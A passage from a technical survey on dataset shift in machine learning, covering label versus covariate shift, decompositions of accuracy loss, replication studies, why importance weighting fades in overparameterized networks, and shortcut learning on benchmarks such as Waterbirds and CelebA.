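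The scheme requires researchers to know the direction of causation, which is not always clear. Moreno-Torres and colleagues gave credit card fraud as a case where x causes y, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. But one could equally say that a thief spends in a certain way because the card is stolen, and Zhang and colleagues use fraud detection to illustrate label shift. The closing list in the 2012 paper also mistakenly gives p(y|x) as fixed under prior probability shift, whereas the paper's earlier definition fixes p(x|y). With p(y|x) fixed, p(y) can change only if p(x) does, which would make it a covariate shift.

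Usage still conflicts in 2026. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) keeps the name "prior probability shift" and defines concept shift as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed. Zhang and colleagues say "label shift" and take the absence of concept drift to mean that p(x|y) is fixed. Each usage follows one half of the 2012 definition. Storkey's smoking ban, for example, also changes the typical habits of people with lung cancer, and therefore p(x|y), so it counts as concept drift under the second definition but not as concept shift under the first.

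### One labelled set and one unlabelled set

The name came with a standard problem, in which a researcher has one labelled training set and one unlabelled test set. Storkey described this problem as a special case of transfer learning, which uses data from several related settings to improve prediction in one of them. Dataset shift is the case with two settings and no labels in the second.

These materials are often not enough to identify the shift. In the spam example, the filter flagged 50% of the training mail and 26% of the new mail. If the cause was label shift, 20% of the new mail is spam, and a flagged message is spam with probability 0.69. If it was covariate shift, 30.8% of the new mail is spam, and that probability is still 0.90. Both explanations fit the filter's decisions perfectly, so collecting more unlabelled mail would not distinguish them on that evidence. Checking 50 flagged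 messages by hand probably would, since about 35 should be spam under label shift and 45 under covariate shift.

Storkey saw this as the main difficulty. He wrote that unless the modeler knows something about which shifts are possible, the training data may be of no use in the new setting, and the test inputs are the only evidence of what has changed. He thought it negligent to deploy a model without first testing it in the setting where it would be used, and he thought even a few labels from that setting would reveal a good deal about the shift. He allowed exceptions for single predictions about the future, such as an election forecast, because the labels arrive too late.

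Storkey ended his chapter by asking whether, with so much data available, one labelled and one unlabelled dataset were the best way to express the problem. He preferred several training sets, because the differences between them show what kinds of change occur. A company with labelled mail from ten offices could see whether the offices differ mainly in how much spam they receive or in what the spam looks like. It could then assume that an eleventh office differs from them in the same way, an assumption Storkey thought would be fair in many situations.

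## How often does real data change only in its inputs?

Importance weights require p(y|x) to stay the same, but unlabelled test data cannot show whether it has. The spam filter's decisions, for example, fitted both label shift and covariate shift. The probability of drawing a particular set of test inputs is the product of p_test(x) over those inputs, which does not depend on p_test(y|x). Unlabelled inputs can therefore reveal a change in p(x) but not in p(y|x).

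A lender who compares only the inputs could be misled in either direction. The group rule (all of A, a third of B) sharply changes the mix of groups but doesn't change the repayment rate within each group. The outcome rule (all repayers, half the defaulters) changes the repayment rates, but group A makes up 54% of the loans, close to its 50% share of applicants.

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, measures the two changes separately. Pool equal numbers of cases from two datasets and let z record which dataset each case came from. The information that inputs and labels together give about z splits into two parts:

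I(z; x, y) = I(z; x) + I(z; y | x)

The first part is the information about z in the inputs alone. The second is the information the label adds once the input is known. The second part is zero under covariate shift, and estimating it requires labels from both datasets. To estimate it, Oda trains one classifier to predict z from x and another to predict z from x and y, then subtracts the average logarithmic loss of the second classifier on held-out cases from that of the first. When the lender's loans are compared with all applicants, the first part is 0.034 and the second is 0 under the group rule. Under the outcome rule, they are about 0.001 and 0.008.

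The two parts sum to at most ln 2, or 0.693. If the inputs almost identify the dataset, the first part is close to that limit and the second must be small whether or not the relation changed, so a value near zero is inconclusive. If the inputs of the two datasets do not overlap at all, the two relations cannot be compared at any input, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* treats the usual measure of a change in p(y|x) as ill-defined. Oda also applied the method to a benchmark of insect-sensor recordings with documented changes. The first part was between 0.26 and 0.31 and the second between 0.13 and 0.24, so both the inputs and the relation had changed.

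### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Even with labels, a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the relation changed, because the model may simply be meeting harder or unfamiliar inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the fall between these causes. Write r_train(x) for the model's average loss at input x under the training relation, and r_test(x) for the same quantity under the test relation. The two can be compared only at inputs that occur in both populations, so the method introduces a shared distribution s(x), proportional to p_train(x) p_test(x)/(p_train(x) + p_test(x)), which is large where both densities are large. The increase in loss is then

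R_test − R_train = (E_s[r_train] − E_train[r_train]) + E_s[r_test − r_train] + (E_test[r_test] − E_s[r_test])

The first term is the extra loss from moving towards inputs common to both populations. The second is the effect of the change in how outcomes depend on inputs, with the inputs held fixed. The third is the extra loss on inputs that are common in the test data but rare or absent in the training data.

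Nobody can sample from s(x) directly, so Cai and colleagues reweight the data they have. With equal numbers of training and test cases, they train a classifier to tell the two apart. They then weight each training case by its estimated probability of being a test case, and each test case by its estimated probability of being a training case. Unlike importance weights, these weights never exceed 1 before rescaling.

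Under the lender's outcome rule, the crude model that predicts repayment for everybody has an error of 14.3% on the loans and 25% on all applicants. Changed repayment rates account for 9.6 points of the 10.7-point rise, and the changed mix of groups accounts for the other 1.1. Under the group rule, the error rises from 17.5% to 25%, and the changed mix accounts for all 7.5 points.

Cai and colleagues trained models on census records to predict whether a person has a job, and on satellite images to classify land use. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost, in percentage points.

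| Training data and test data | Shared inputs | Changed relation | Inputs rare in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education; Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| People aged 25 or under; all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Mostly people aged 25 or under; all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary network | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, network with aligned features | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

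In the first case, accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

Both age cases are covariate shifts, but they need different remedies. A model trained only on people 25 and under needs data on older people. When the sample included older people but had too many young ones, reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. This gain is puzzlingly large, because the shift had lowered accuracy by only about 7.5 points and a model trained on additional data from all ages reached just 73%. Something other than the weights may have contributed.

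For the satellite images, the inputs in the decomposition are the features a network computes in its second-to-last layer. The training images dated from before 2013, and the test images dated from 2016 or later and covered a different mix of regions. The ordinary network's drop in performance came entirely from the change in the distribution of its features. A second network was trained with DANN, a method for learning features that have the same distribution in training and test. This nearly removed the drop due to changed features, but the relation between features and labels now differed between training and test, and the network did no better overall.

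The middle term measures lost accuracy, so it can miss changes in p(y|x) that cancel out. If group A's repayment rate fell from 90% to 80% while group B's rose from 60% to 70%, the crude model would be right as often as before. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, therefore test whether either kind of shift has caused a large loss in any sizeable subgroup. In their example, a model that predicts hospital readmission is right 85% of the time in one hospital and 83% in another, but this small difference could hide a harmful one among some patients.

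### Tables of people and places

The broadest evidence on which kind of shift dominates comes from tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied Cai and colleagues' decomposition to five datasets of American census records, traffic accidents and taxi trips. They trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on one place or year and tested it on another. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and test populations. In 87.2% of these pairs, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes accounted for more than half of the fall (the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%).

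The next table shows seven examples. The last column gives R², which measures how well a model's accuracy on the training population predicted its accuracy on the test population, across 22 learning methods with 200 settings each.

| Task and populations | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
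| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly old | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last case by sampling Californians by age, because none of their natural shifts between places showed strong covariate shift. Accuracy on the training population was a good guide to which model would do best on the new population only in the last two cases.

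The 87% figure applies to large falls in accuracy and comes from only seven settings. Each setting has one training population and several test populations, so the 169 pairs are not independent. Milder shifts may look different. Liu and colleagues also examined five standard benchmarks that compare demographic groups (for instance, training on white men and testing on non-white women). They found that a model trained on the larger group did almost as well on the smaller group as a model trained on the smaller group itself. They suspect that tabular data shows so much conditional shift because it leaves out relevant facts, such as local economic conditions. A photograph, by contrast, usually contains most of what a person needs to label it.

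The same team extended the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs in a 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Changes in p(y|x) are still the most common kind of shift. Methods that guard against the worst case within a set of possible shifts did no better than ordinary training.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) provides only weak evidence that the covariate shift assumption holds more often than Liu and colleagues' result suggests. It classes four of eight business-data tasks as mainly covariate shift and the other four as a mixture. But it compares the distributions of inputs and labels and the change in accuracy, and never compares p(y|x) directly. Accuracy rose most on the four tasks it classes as mixtures, which could also happen if the test data contained more easy cases.

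### Replicated experiments

Social scientists often reweight an experiment's participants to predict what it would find elsewhere. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested this on two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments as closely as they could. The projects include 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, the researchers took the full results from one and only the participants' characteristics from the other, including age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They adjusted the first site's result to match the second site's participants and calculated an interval that should contain the second site's result 95% of the time.

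The intervals contained the second site's result less often than that. Some did worse than intervals that ignored the differences between sites, because the adjustment understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjusted estimates were not reliably closer to the second site's result than unadjusted ones. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. An earlier study of another multi-site project had found that adjustment gave the right answer on average. Jin and colleagues reply that errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average and still be large at individual sites.

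More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues found that the conditional shift in the same data was usually smaller than the covariate shift. They measured the change in each characteristic in units of its standard deviation, and did the same for the part of the result that the characteristics did not explain. A smaller conditional shift can still move the average result more if the characteristics explain little of the variance. Suppose they explain 4% of the variance of an outcome whose standard deviation is 1. The explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the unexplained part 0.98. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in the explained part moves the average by 0.06, while a shift of 0.15 standard deviations in the unexplained part moves it by about 0.15.

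Researchers can therefore use the observed change in inputs as a rough upper limit on the unobserved change in the relation. Jin and colleagues did this and obtained reliable intervals much shorter than worst-case ones. The limit is an empirical regularity, which they explain with a model of many small, random differences between sites. They warn against relying on it when the differences are systematic, as when one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people.

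### The second ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed its original procedure to build a new test set, ImageNet-v2, and found that models were 11 to 14 points less accurate on it. They had tried to keep the difficulty the same by matching each image's selection frequency, the share of human annotators who accept its proposed label.

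Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to this matching. Recht and colleagues had estimated each frequency from about ten annotators, so the estimates were noisy. The new images came from a pool with many poor candidates, so an image that scored 75% was more likely to be overrated than underrated. ImageNet's own images had already passed a quality filter, so the same score tended to underrate them. This is another case of regression to the mean. In Engstrom and colleagues' simple illustrative model, matching with ten annotators can produce a set as difficult as a mix of 71% properly matched images and 29% unfiltered ones.

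They then showed each image to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with 71% and 73% in the original measurements. Reweighting the new images to match the remeasured frequencies cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies measured with 40 annotators are still somewhat noisy, and a statistical model that corrected for this noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The difference in selection frequency therefore accounts for about 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

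Most of this apparent loss of accuracy came from a harder mix of images, which is consistent with covariate shift. But selection frequency is measured for an image paired with a proposed label, and a low value can mean that the label is wrong. If the new set contains more wrong labels, p(y|x) differs too, and covariate shift may not account for all 8.1 points. The remaining 3.6 points could reflect other differences between the images or years of tuning models to the original test set.

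### Where the assumption is reasonable

The assumption of covariate shift is most credible when researchers know that selection depended only on recorded inputs, as when a survey team interviews people in one region at three times the rate of people in another. Selection of this kind guarantees that p(y|x) is the same in the sample as in the population it came from, but p(y|x) may still differ in another country, or in the same country five years later.

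The assumption is also plausible when people assign labels by looking at the input, as they do with photographs, provided the labelling rules stay the same. If the rules change, the inputs can look the same as before, and, as Oda notes, monitoring the inputs will not detect the change.

Covariate shift is a much riskier assumption when a model based on a few recorded characteristics is moved from one place to another. Hospitals are an important example, but direct evidence is scarce. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) notes that few public medical datasets cover several hospitals. It cites a study of one that does, the American intensive-care database eICU, in which several leading methods for handling shifts failed to improve predictions of death in hospital. That failure does not show which kind of shift was responsible. *Beyond the Training Distribution*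 (2026) uses eICU hospitals whose patients differ in age and ethnicity, but simulates the outcomes in one set of experiments so that the true error is known. This can test whether a method works under its assumptions, but not how often real hospitals meet them.

Some researchers have rejected the assumption for their own data. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* uses records from a private employment agency to estimate how many Japanese workers gain a pay rise of more than 10% when they change jobs. The records contain too few characteristics to assume that clients and other workers who share them fare alike. The study instead assumes that the rates for the two groups differ by the same factor at every input. If that factor were 0.8, a 50% rate among one group of clients would imply 40% among similar workers in general. Checking that the factor is constant would again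 require labels from the wider population.

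## Why does weighting have little effect on large neural networks?

Even when only the input distribution has changed, importance weights may have little effect if the model can fit every training example. In Shimodaira's account, weights matter because a misspecified model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. A model that fits every training example has a loss close to zero on each one, so its weighted average loss is also close to zero whatever the weights.

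Neural networks with more parameters than training examples often fit their data this closely. They may still be wrong on new examples, because many different networks fit the same training data but disagree elsewhere. Weighting therefore matters only if it changes which of these networks training produces.

### An experiment with cats and dogs

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10. They multiplied the loss on one class by a constant, using 17 weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. For each weighting, they trained nine networks from different random starting points. Class weights correct for label shift, but they multiply the loss in the same way as weights for covariate shift.

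Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. The effect then faded, and after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) most weightings gave about the same share of dogs as no weighting. Byrd and Lipton also took a majority vote of the nine networks for each weighting. On average, 82% of the 17 votes agreed on a test image, while networks that differed only in their starting points agreed 78% of the time. Majority votes vary less than single networks, which favors higher agreement among the votes, but the comparison gives no sign that changing the weights affected the labels more than changing the starting points did.

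Byrd and Lipton tested whether the weights had little effect only because cats and dogs look so different. They flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. The networks could still fit all the labels, and the weights still had little effect.

The effect of weighting can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Practitioners usually stop after three or four. In earlier work on label shift, Lipton had trained weighted image classifiers for 10 epochs, while some networks in Byrd and Lipton's experiments needed up to 200. A benefit from weighting may therefore depend on stopping training early.

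Some forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, preserved part of the effect of weighting. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, did so, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, and Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. Removing images of one class clearly changed the predictions, and weighting the remaining images did not reverse the change.

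### Why the effect fades

The explanation is clearest for a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1. Its score f(x) is positive when it predicts +1, and the margin m = y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is close to e^(−m) when the margin is large. Suppose the data are separable, so that some straight boundary classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then behaves as follows:

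1. Once every margin is positive, scaling up all the parameters makes every margin larger and the loss smaller. No finite parameters minimise the loss, so they keep growing.
2. Each example influences the next step in proportion to e^(−m). An example with a margin of 10 has about 22,000 times the influence of one with a margin of 20. If the parameters double, these margins become 20 and 40, and the ratio rises to about 485 million.
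3. Only the examples nearest the boundary therefore matter in the end. The boundary approaches the maximum-margin separator, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.
4. A weight c changes an example's loss from e^(−m) to c e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − ln c)). This is the same as subtracting ln c from its margin. Even for a weight of 256, the subtraction is only about 5.5, which becomes negligible as the margins grow.

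*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that, on separable data, gradient descent without weights converges to the maximum-margin separator. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that positive weights change the speed of convergence but not the limit. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and the extra copies do not move the separator because they lie at the same point as the original.

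Two training points are enough to show both the limit and how slowly training approaches it. Put a point with label +1 and weight c at x = 1, and a point with label −1 and weight 1 at x = −1. The score is f(x) = ax + b, so the two margins are u = a + b and v = a − b. With the loss e^(−m) and very small steps, the margins grow at rates 2c e^(−u) and 2e^(−v). Starting from a = b = 0, after training time t they are

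u = ln(1 + 2ct) and v = ln(1 + 2t)

The boundary lies where the score is zero, at x = −b/a = −(u − v)/(u + v). The table shows its position.

| Training time t | Weight 1 | Weight 4 | Weight 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.70 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both points are on the correct side of the boundary in every row, so training accuracy can't be used to tell how much of the effect remains. Between the first and fourth rows the loss falls almost a millionfold, but with a weight of 256 the boundary covers only about three quarters of the distance to its limit. Soudry and colleagues proved that, in general, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the distance to the limiting direction usually shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. A large weight can therefore still affect the boundary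 at the end of any realistic training run.

Xu and colleagues found that weights speed up convergence if they are largest on the examples nearest the boundary. If no straight boundary separates the data, the weights also affect the boundary a linear classifier converges to. For certain neural networks that do separate the data, they proved that as the penalty on the parameters shrinks to zero, the margin approaches its maximum whatever the weights. *Position* (2026), a paper on research methods in machine learning, cites experiments in which the margins of image classifiers kept growing after the networks had fitted all their training data, as the theory predicts. The limit depends on the training algorithm, though. Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, leads to a different limit, but Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of the weights fade with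 Adam too.

### Other losses and changing weights

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to weights that change during training and to the squared loss. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. The squared loss needs a different argument because it reaches zero at finite parameters.

Each step of gradient descent on a linear model adds some multiple of every training input to the parameters, and weighting the examples changes only the multiples. If there are more parameters than examples and no input is a combination of the others, only one set of parameters reachable this way from a given starting point fits every label. Every weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at those parameters. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits,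 five zeros and a one. Training without weights, with fixed weights and with changing weights all produced the same parameters.

Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models. They also showed that an L2 penalty changes this only if it is strong enough to raise the training error noticeably. In practice, networks may be too narrow for these theorems to apply, and training may stop too soon. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) proves that weighted training can have a tighter error bound than unweighted training in selected regions of the input space. The two results are compatible because the earlier theorems concern the model that long training produces, while the 2025 bound concerns the statistical error of the best weighted fit.

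### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied weighting on Waterbirds, a dataset they built to contain a misleading correlation. The images are photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. A model that relies on the background does well on average but badly on the mismatched groups. The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

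They compared ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

| | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
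| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard regularisation, both methods fitted every training image. Group DRO still did better on the worst group, so its weights still had some effect. The theory's prediction was more accurate on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with few blond men, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Both methods reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group under standard settings. With a strong penalty, ordinary training reached 37.8% and group DRO 86.7%.

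Strong regularisation made ordinary training worse because the network could no longer fit all the training data and lost accuracy on the rarest images. On Waterbirds, its training accuracy on the worst group fell from 100% to 35.7%. Regularisation had restored the trade-off between errors that exists in a misspecified model, so weighting could again affect which errors the network made.

Fixed weights could also help once the researchers had tuned the penalty and the stopping time. Giving each group equal influence raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fixed weights lowered it slightly, from 66.4% to 64.8%.

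### Why larger models did worse

If fitting every example weakens the weights, a larger model may benefit less from them. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this by weighting the groups equally and varying the size of the model. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for the largest ones. On Waterbirds, the best model had 90 features and a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the data had errors of at least 42.4%. Larger models had lower average error on both datasets. The Waterbirds test trained only a logistic regression on random combinations of features from a fixed network.

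Their explanation depends on how many examples a model has to memorise. The maximum-margin separator has the smallest parameters of any classifier that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and memorising an exception requires larger parameters. Suppose 950 training images have the usual background and 50 do not. A model that goes by the background has to memorise the 50 exceptions. If the bird itself is hard to make out in a tenth of all the images, a model that goes by the bird has to memorise 100. The first model needs smaller parameters, and giving the 50 unusual images more weight changes neither count. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so heavy weights on them push it towards using the bird.

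Discarding 900 of the usual images does change how many images a model has to memorise. Of the 100 left, a model that goes by the background still has to memorise 50, but one that goes by the bird has to memorise only 10. Discarding data wastes information that weighting would keep, but it gave a better model on CelebA. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted model, and about the same average error.

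### Ways to restore the effect

Wang and colleagues argued that weighting has little effect because of the loss function, not the size of the model. They replaced the exponential tail of the logistic loss with a polynomial one, such as 1/m for a large margin m. Multiplying this loss by a weight c gives c/m, or 1/(m/c), which is equivalent to dividing the margin by c. With the exponential tail, the weight only subtracts ln c from the margin. Dividing by c has the same proportional effect even when margins are large.

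In the two-point example, the margins under this loss grow at rates 2c/u² and 2/v², so their ratio approaches the cube root of c. The boundary settles at −0.23 for a weight of 4 and −0.73 for a weight of 256, instead of returning to zero. Wang and colleagues also proved a cubic relationship for two clusters of data of unequal size. If one class is τ times as common as the other in training and equally common at test, the weight that works is about τ³ rather than the usual importance weight τ.

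They tested the new loss on CIFAR-10 with ten cats for every dog, and on 2% of the CelebA training data. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test sets. "Larger weights" are the usual weights raised to the power 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for CelebA.

| | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, no weights | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary loss, usual weights | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Ordinary loss, usual weights, early stopping | 62.5% | 84.9% |
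| Polynomial loss, no weights | 56.4% | 78.5% |
| Polynomial loss, usual weights | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| Polynomial loss, larger weights | 63.0% | 82.7% |
| Polynomial loss, larger weights, early stopping | 63.5% | 85.9% |

When training ran to the end, the weights helped only with the polynomial loss. But early stopping with the ordinary loss did almost as well on CIFAR-10 and better on CelebA. Discarding data to balance the training set also worked well. On CelebA's worst group, training with the ordinary loss on a balanced subset reached 72.1% accuracy, though results varied widely between runs, while a tuned polynomial loss with weights reached 53.3%.

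Byrd and Lipton pointed out that early stopping and penalties make the effect of importance weights depend on a stopping time or penalty chosen for other reasons, even though the weights themselves follow from the two distributions. In the two-point example, a weight of 256 at t = 100 moves the boundary about as far as a weight of 4 at t = 1. Practitioners can choose the stopping time by measuring accuracy on labelled data that resemble the test population, but importance weighting for covariate shift was meant to work without such labels.

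Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network in the ordinary way and then replaced only its last layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction. They fitted the new layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each.

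The method works if the network has already learned useful features but combines them badly. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey. A network trained on the original images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Fitting the last layer to held-out images worked better than fitting it to the training images again.

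A new last layer cannot supply features the network never learned. In one artificial test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit predicted the label perfectly in training. The network's features contained too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to work well. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical images, retraining the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to misleading correlations.

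### Do the results apply to current models?

ResNet-50 and BERT are small by the standards of 2026, so the accuracy figures above are mainly of historical interest. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of Byrd and Lipton's tests, again with small models. The effect of the weights faded as before, and an L2 penalty restored it only when the training data were balanced. Practitioners mostly use weights because their data are unbalanced, so this result makes the penalty less promising as a remedy.

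The mathematics has held up better than the figures, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the maximum-margin theorem as a standard example of how training selects one solution among many. But the theorem's conditions do not hold at every stage of training a current language model. In pretraining, the model typically sees most of its text only a few times and cannot predict every next word with certainty, so its loss stays well above zero and weights can still affect the result. Fine-tuning on a small labelled set comes closer to the theorem's conditions if it continues for many epochs. If it stops after three or four, as was usual with BERT, the effect of the weights may not have had time to fade.

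## Is the failure of a shortcut a covariate shift?

The backgrounds in Waterbirds are an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is meant to work. The bird is the core feature, the one the model should use instead. A model that relies on a shortcut fails when the relation between the shortcut and the label changes, so its failure always involves some dataset shift. That shift need not be a covariate shift, as three small examples show.

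Let the core feature c, the shortcut b and the label y each be 0 or 1. The two labels are equally common, and c and b are independent among cases with the same label.

| | Noisy core feature | Perfect core feature | Two perfect features |
|---|---|---|---|
| c matches the label, training and test | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| b matches the label, training | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| b matches the label, test | 10% | 50% | 50% |
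| Type of shift | Conditional | Covariate | Covariate, without overlap |

### A noisy core feature

Take a case with c = 1 and b = 0. The probability that its label is 1 is

in training: (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08/0.26 = 0.31

at test: (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.72/0.74 = 0.97

The input is the same but p(y|x) has changed, so this is a conditional shift. When b and c disagree in training, b is right more often, so the best rule is to follow b. That rule is right 90% of the time in training but 10% at test, while following c would be right 80% of the time in both.

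Importance weights do not help. The two features agree in 74% of training cases and 26% of test cases, so the weights are 0.35 where they agree and 2.85 where they disagree. Both labels get the same weight at any one input, so in the weighted training data the probability that c matches the label when the features disagree is still 0.31, and the best rule is still to follow b. Weighted validation would estimate test accuracy at 77% for following b and 48% for following c, but the true figures are 10% and 80%.

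Someone who knows that c is the stable feature can do better, even without test labels. If b matches a share q of the test labels, the features agree in 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) of test cases. Setting this to 0.26 gives q = 0.1. But someone who wrongly believes that b is the stable feature can make the same calculation and conclude that c now matches only 20% of the labels. Both explanations give the same distribution of test inputs.

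*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes this kind of shift in its definition. During training, a spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, but in deployment it adds none. The example would fit this definition if b matched half the test labels, and the probability above would then change from 0.31 to 0.80.

### A perfect core feature

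If c always gives the label, then p(y|c, b) is the same in training and at test, so a change in how often b matches the label is a covariate shift. Suppose b and c agree in 95% of training cases and 50% of test cases. The weights are then 0.50/0.95 = 0.53 where they agree and 0.50/0.05 = 10 where they disagree. Predicting the label from b alone is right in 95% of the training cases. Weighting those cases lowers the figure to 50%, which is the accuracy at test. The weights therefore reveal the shortcut, but they reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 examples to 190.

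By the 2026 definition, b is not spurious here, because it adds no information about y once c is known. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which p(b|y) changes and p(c|y) does not, and treats a perfect core feature as one of the most typical cases.

In theory, this shift needs no correction. The rule "follow c" gives the correct label for every training example, so by Shimodaira's result, a model that can represent this rule should learn it without importance weights, given enough data. In practice, networks still rely on shortcuts in tasks of this kind, including Waterbirds.

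### A shortcut without exceptions

Now suppose b also matches every training label. Inputs on which c and b disagree make up half of the test population and never occur in training, so their weights are undefined. Four rules fit the training data perfectly: follow c, follow b, predict 1 if both features are 1, and predict 1 if either is. If c gives the true label, these rules are right in 100%, 50%, 75% and 75% of test cases, respectively.

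Assuming covariate shift does not settle whether the label equals c everywhere or b everywhere. In both cases p(y|x) stays fixed, and both are consistent with the same training data and unlabelled test inputs. Where the features disagree, any prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other. The test errors of any rule in the two cases therefore add up to at least 50%, so at least one of them is 25% or more.

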